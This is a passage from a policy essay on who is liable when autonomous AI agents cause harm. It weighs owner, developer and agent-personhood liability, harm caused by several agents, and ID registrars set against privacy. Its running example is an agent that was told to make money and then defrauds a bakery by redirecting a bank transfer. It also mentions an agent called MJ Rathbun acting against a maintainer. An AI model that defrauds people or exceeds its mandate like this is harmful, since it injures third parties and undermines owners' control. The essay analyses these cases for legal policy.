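Disclosure laws require much less than either scheme. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that people who know this may still not know which system it is. Matplotlib's maintainers, for example, knew that MJ Rathbun was software but did not know whom to contact. The 2025 paper suggests that the requirement could be extended to include identifiers, which would make it considerably more useful to someone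 with a complaint.

### Making the owner pay

Suppose the police find the man. He says, truthfully, that he only told the agent to make money and never imagined it would commit fraud.

Existing law was mostly written for other situations. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told the panel covered by Biometric Update that credit-card rules currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. The bakery paid by bank transfer, which those rules don't cover. Lawyers also developed the large body of law about acting on another's behalf for human representatives, such as estate agents.

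Hadfield and Koh describe two ways forward. One is to require every agent that makes contracts or transactions to be registered to a person or company accountable for everything it does. There is a strong case for this. The man chose to start the agent, would have kept its profits and could have stopped it at any time. If he must pay for the damage, he has a reason to limit its access, check on it or leave it switched off. The court also doesn't need to decide what the agent intended. Moltbook's terms of service already take this approach.

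Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. Even strict liability for defective products has exceptions for unforeseeable causes. When a human agent causes harm, the principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. Telling an AI agent to "go make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority very unclear. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that if a founder staffed a start-up with unsupervised AI agents, it would be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did.

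Some kind of harm still seems foreseeable when anyone gives a capable agent an open-ended goal and then ignores the agent. The man's excuse will also get weaker as more cases like his become public.

If agents had to ask before taking important actions, owners could protect themselves and courts could get clearer evidence. Chan and colleagues note in a 2025 paper that a recorded approval makes it easier to assign responsibility. But NIST has warned against overusing human approvals, partly because people get tired of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. If the man had clicked "approve" 400 times that day, his approval of the bakery message would prove very little about what he knew.

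Developers are the other obvious people to hold liable. If a model tends to commit fraud whenever somebody tells it to make money, its developer can fix that for every owner at once, while an individual owner may not know about it. But a developer can't control what owners write in their agents' personality files. Holding developers liable for everything would make them pay for their customers' malice, and they would probably respond by restricting what honest customers can do. It makes more sense to hold developers liable for faults in the model and owners for how they use it, though courts will often struggle to separate the two.

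### Making the agent pay

The second route Hadfield and Koh describe is to treat an agent as a legal person, as the law already treats companies. Victims could sue the agent in its own name, and a court could seize its assets. Legal personhood would not require anyone to believe that the agent is conscious, just as it doesn't for companies.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the best argument for giving agents a legal identity. Agents can split and swarm, so after an accident a court may be unable to establish which AI was responsible, and liability, licensing and shutdown all depend on knowing that. The paper proposes a corporate form for agents, the A-corp. Agents with something at stake can then be expected to organise themselves into units that the law can recognise, so the state would not have to work out which of them share goals. For example, an A-corp that let any agent spend its money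 would soon run out, so it would have a reason to control who acted in its name.

This assumes that agents will try to avoid losses, or that careless ones will go out of business. In Mikaelson and colleagues' game, models rarely made coherent trade-offs to avoid a penalty. Agents running a business might behave differently, but it would be unwise to base a liability system on that assumption before testing it.

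Legal personhood could also shield the people behind the agents from liability. Suppose an operator sets up 100 agents as separate legal persons, with €1,000 each. Each agent earns the operator €300, for a total of €30,000, and then one of them causes a loss of €200,000. If only that agent is liable, the court can seize only its €1,000. The operator still gains €29,000, and the victim bears €199,000 of the loss. If the operator were liable for the whole loss, the same business would lose €170,000, so the operator would have a good reason not to start it.

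Before recognising an agent, the law could require it to have enough assets or insurance to pay for damage it causes. Hadfield and Koh accept that personhood would need rules on what agents own and how courts can seize it. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent before covering it. But someone would have to estimate the worst damage an agent could do, and a requirement high enough to cover that damage might exclude most harmless agents.

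Another reply is that an agent's personhood needn't replace its operator's liability. An employee who injures someone can be liable along with the employer, and the law could treat agents and operators similarly. Personhood would then largely stop shielding operators from liability, but victims would still have to find the operator, so it would no longer avoid the problem of tracing.

Defenders of personhood can also point out that companies create the same danger, and that courts sometimes make owners pay when a company is a sham. But setting up a sham company takes some effort, while an operator could create thousands of agents with a script, as happened on Moltbook. For now it seems better to pursue owners and developers, who have money and can change what an agent does. Personhood would become more attractive if agents held substantial assets and no human could realistically control what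 the agents did.

### Harm that a group causes

Liability is harder to assign when several agents contribute to the harm. Suppose four agents, each with its own operator, were involved in the bakery fraud. One collected the names of local firms and their suppliers from public websites. Another wrote a template for announcing a change of bank, and a third translated it. The fourth found all this on a shared forum and sent the message. Only the fourth clearly did anything wrong, and its operator may be unable to pay damages. A rule for deployers would apply to all four companies, even though three could show that their agents did ordinary work.

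*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that would check each governed action against its legal terms before the action happens. This form of regimentation could stop the fourth agent if the terms were specific enough. The first three would probably pass, because each of their steps was lawful.

IDs don't solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues' links connect an agent to its creators and to the agents it created, but not to agents that advised or recruited it. PHASEONE[big], for example, sent hundreds of assignments to agents it had not created, so those agents' links would not have shown its influence. OpenAI ran the whole group, so outsiders knew which company to blame. If 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 different operators, each operator could have blamed the others.

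The law could make each operator liable for the full loss and let the operators recover shares from one another. The bakery would then get its money back as long as one of the four could pay, but the one who paid might be the translator's operator, who did nothing wrong. It may be fairer to put duties on the owner of the forum, who could see the whole exchange and stop it. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an incident without locking people out. This would work only if most agents used those channels.

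Sometimes the participants have only a developer in common. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of an agent, working in many firms, may all make the same mistake. If thousands of owners each suffer or cause a small loss as a result, treating the losses as separate accidents would be wasteful, and the developer is the natural party to sue.

### Finding operators without exposing them

Flanagan asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for, most of whom will never commit fraud. Chan and colleagues worry that reduced anonymity would discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas, and would put some at risk from harassers.

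An agent's ID can expose its user even if it contains no name, because the times and details of the agent's actions may be enough to identify the person. Advertisers could track a personal assistant across websites by its ID, as they now track browsers by their cookies, and learn what its owner likes. A deployer's list of which ID belongs to which customer would be valuable to thieves and to governments looking for critics, and Moltbook's exposed database shows that a leak is a realistic risk.

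A trusted intermediary could reduce these risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme in which a registrar holds the identity of the person behind each agent. Others can verify that such a person exists without learning who it is. The bakery could have refused to deal with unregistered agents, and after the fraud the police could have asked the registrar for a name. Internet providers already hand over customers' details in criminal investigations.

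The same arrangement could ease the Sybil problem, since a registrar could confirm that ten accounts belong to ten different operators without naming any of them. Operators could still pay friends to register. The arrangement also depends on an honest registrar and strict rules about who may ask for names. Chan and colleagues leave those rules open, and a registrar would offer dissidents little protection in a country that jails them.

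Canaries need no register, and nobody has to reveal an identity until someone complains. However, the vendor has to keep records of its customers' sessions and search them, including those of people nobody suspects. Whether canaries intrude less than a register depends on how much session data vendors would have kept anyway.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, aimed at agents that make large payments or contact people. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with tighter limits on how much they could do. This is a reasonable place to start, because an agent that asks strangers to change their suppliers' bank details needs a traceable owner, but one that posts poems on a forum for other agents doesn't. MJ Rathbun is a harder case, because it moved no money and had seemed harmless until a volunteer rejected its code.
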